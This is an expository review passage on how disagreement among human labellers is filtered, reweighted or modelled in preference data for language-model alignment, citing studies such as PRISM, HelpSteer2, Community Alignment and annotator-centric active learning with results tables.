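Developers can remove disagreement from a dataset before anyone trains on it. HelpSteer2's original release left out examples with high disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that the release also gave only average scores, with individual ratings added later. A project can also raise its agreement statistics by dropping the labellers who disagree most often, a practice that *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticizes.

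*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) tested most directly how this affects a language model, comparing five ways of handling disagreement between people's ratings.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
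| Only examples with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about six times as much as keeping only examples with full agreement. Requiring agreement discards examples, so part of that difference could come from having less data. But majority voting, which keeps an answer for each example, also did clearly worse than keeping all the ratings.

Filters based on a reward model's predictions affect contested comparisons differently from filters based on people's votes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether contested pairs have smaller predicted score differences than other pairs. If the predictions carried no information about disagreement, a contested pair would have the smaller difference 50% of the time. With standard reward models, the figure was 40% to 49%, even when the models were trained on every labeller's vote. Uncertainty sampling therefore can't be relied on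 to find contested pairs, and discarding pairs with small predicted differences won't necessarily remove the contested ones.

The same researchers trained reward models to predict a range of opinions about each answer, which raised the figure to between 58% and 65%. A developer could use such a model to find pairs that people are likely to disagree about and send them to more labelers instead of discarding them. However, the model makes many mistakes and needs data with several labels per pair.

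### Tastes that filters pass on

A filter based on a reward model can only be as neutral as the comparisons that trained it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out what those comparisons reward:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference using a few recurring features.
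3. Have a language model describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results. LMArena was formerly called Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
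|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

A reward model can learn these correlations whether or not they are the real reasons for people's choices. When Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on LMArena's votes, it chose correctly on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, against 25% for guessing. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed the refusal feature raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. A filter built on the original reward model would probably favour comparisons in which the unsafe answer won.

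AI judges favor some kinds of answers over others. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge pairs of answers on which people disagreed, where one answer complied with a request and the other refused. The judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Using it to check human labels could therefore remove the views of people who preferred the refusal.

Filtering can also make a majority preference look unanimous. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of labellers in a dataset called Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists. Suppose 100 people each label one such comparison, and 18 choose the paragraphs. A reward model trained on these labels gives lists an 82% chance of winning. If a filter then discards every label to which the model gave less than a 20% chance, it removes all 18 votes for paragraphs, and a reward model trained on the remaining labels learns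 that everyone prefers lists.

Xu and colleagues took a similar risk when they corrected their human labels for RLTHF. Many of the labels they reversed may have been mistakes, but a reward model cannot be used to tell a mistaken label from one that reflects an unusual preference. Movva and colleagues changed labels directly and did not test a filter, so the effect of a filter's bias on the final language model remains unmeasured.

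### Which people and which subjects

Even careful selection can't include views that are missing from the pool. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate their answers. Participants chose their own topics, but some conversations had to be about their values or something controversial.

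Model rankings depended on the subject. Zephyr 7B ranked highly in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those with no set theme, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Rankings also varied by location, with Mistral 7B seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of these shifts may be noise, because rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot.

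Different groups also brought up different subjects. Women and non-binary people discussed gender more often than men did, and older people discussed elections more than younger people did. A developer who recruits a narrow group may therefore miss subjects as well as opinions. But a mix of people discussed most topics, and those who asked nearly the same question still disagreed about the answers.

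To see who is worse off when the sample is narrow, Kirk and colleagues let groups of participants choose one model for everybody. In the US data, the population as a whole did slightly better with the choices of 100 white people than with those of 100 representative people, but non-white people did worse. An average over all users would not have shown that loss. Even the most popular model was chosen only 45% of the time when shown alongside three random others.

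This experiment chose among finished models rather than training a new one. PRISM's participants also all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Still, PRISM suggests that broader recruitment can be affordable. Participants were paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, which came to roughly £15,750, or 23 pence per rated answer, before other costs. The answers were at most about 50 words long, so longer ones would cost more.

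How the answers are generated also limits what people can express. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), one model wrote four answers intended to reflect different values. Those answers differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. If both answers in every pair take the same view, no selection rule can reveal whether people would prefer a different view.

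A dataset can include a subject and still train a reward model to misjudge it. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often. They seem to have lost because sustainability had little to do with the questions. Movva and colleagues don't think the labellers disliked environmentalism, since 75% described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Unless the data include comparisons in which sustainability is relevant, a reward model could also score such answers lower on questions about the environment.

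### Choosing the labeller as well as the comparison

An algorithm can also pick who answers. In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) trained a hate-speech classifier with a separate output for each labeller, to predict each person's answers. They tested it using labels already collected for two datasets, one with six labellers and the other with 18. Training on about 30% of the labels worked nearly as well as training on all of them, hence the reported saving of up to 70%.

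That figure overstates the benefit of selection because it compares selection with using the full dataset. On the larger dataset, random choice was about as good as the selection rules for predicting the majority's label. The rule that Wang and Plank recommend picks texts on which the group's combined prediction is uncertain and has every available labeller label them, so it doesn't choose between people. A rule that picked individual labellers worked well on only one of the two datasets.

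van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested rules that choose one labeller for each selected text. One of their datasets, DICES, has 990 chatbot conversations whose safety was judged by 172 people, with about 73 judgements per conversation. The table shows results when the conversations were chosen at random. Distance measures how far the classifier's predictions were from the labels, with zero a perfect match. The worst-served people are the 10% whose labels it matched least well.

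| How the labeller was chosen | Distance from all labels | Distance for the worst-served people | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (full dataset) | 0.105 | 0.479 | none |
| At random | 0.100 | 0.453 | 36.8% |
| Most inclined to give the rarest label | 0.101 | 0.450 | 32.7% |
| Least familiar with similar texts | 0.103 | 0.447 | 35.5% |
| Least similar to the other labellers | 0.142 | 0.370 | 30.0% |

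Choosing labellers at random saved as many labels as any of the rules for choosing them, so the rules' value is in whose views the classifier represents. Choosing the most unusual labeller brought predictions closer to the worst-served people but further from the labels as a whole. It hardly improved the classifier's score for predicting those people's labels (16.9 compared with 16.7), so the classifier may mainly have become less confident in the majority view. On a dataset with only 23 labellers, the rules made little difference. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that the approach needs a large and varied pool of labellers.

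For preference data, the survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that score every combination of comparison $q$ and labeller $j$ and pick the best:

$$(q, j) = \arg\max_{q,\,j} A(q, j)$$

Here $A$ is an acquisition rule, such as expected information gain. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a D-optimal rule and allows a person's reliability to vary by subject.

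Most of these methods give each person a reliability factor, which can exclude people a developer wants to hear from. Suppose someone agrees with the majority on half of the comparisons and consistently disagrees on the other half because they value different things. Their fitted reliability will be close to zero, so the algorithm treats their labels as noise and sends comparisons to other people instead.

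Personalized reward models avoid this by giving people different scores. In one version that Liu and colleagues describe,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v^\top \Theta(\phi_A - \phi_B)}}$$

where $v$ describes the labeller, $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ describe the answers, and $\Theta$ is learned from the labels. An acquisition rule could then look for people whose preferences the model can't yet predict. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) proposes a broader choice, in which the algorithm decides whether to ask a language model or a person, and which person, for example someone from a minority.

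Movva and colleagues ran a small test with real preference data. They fitted a model to Community Alignment labellers who had rated few conversations, then adjusted it for each of the others, changing only its estimate of how much that person liked paragraphs or lists. Using sixteen conversations per person for this adjustment improved predictions of their other choices by 1.1 points of AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks likely choices above unlikely ones. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those with the sharpest contrast between paragraphs and lists helped more than choosing at random. They limited the adjustment to formatting because adapting political content to each user could create echo chambers.
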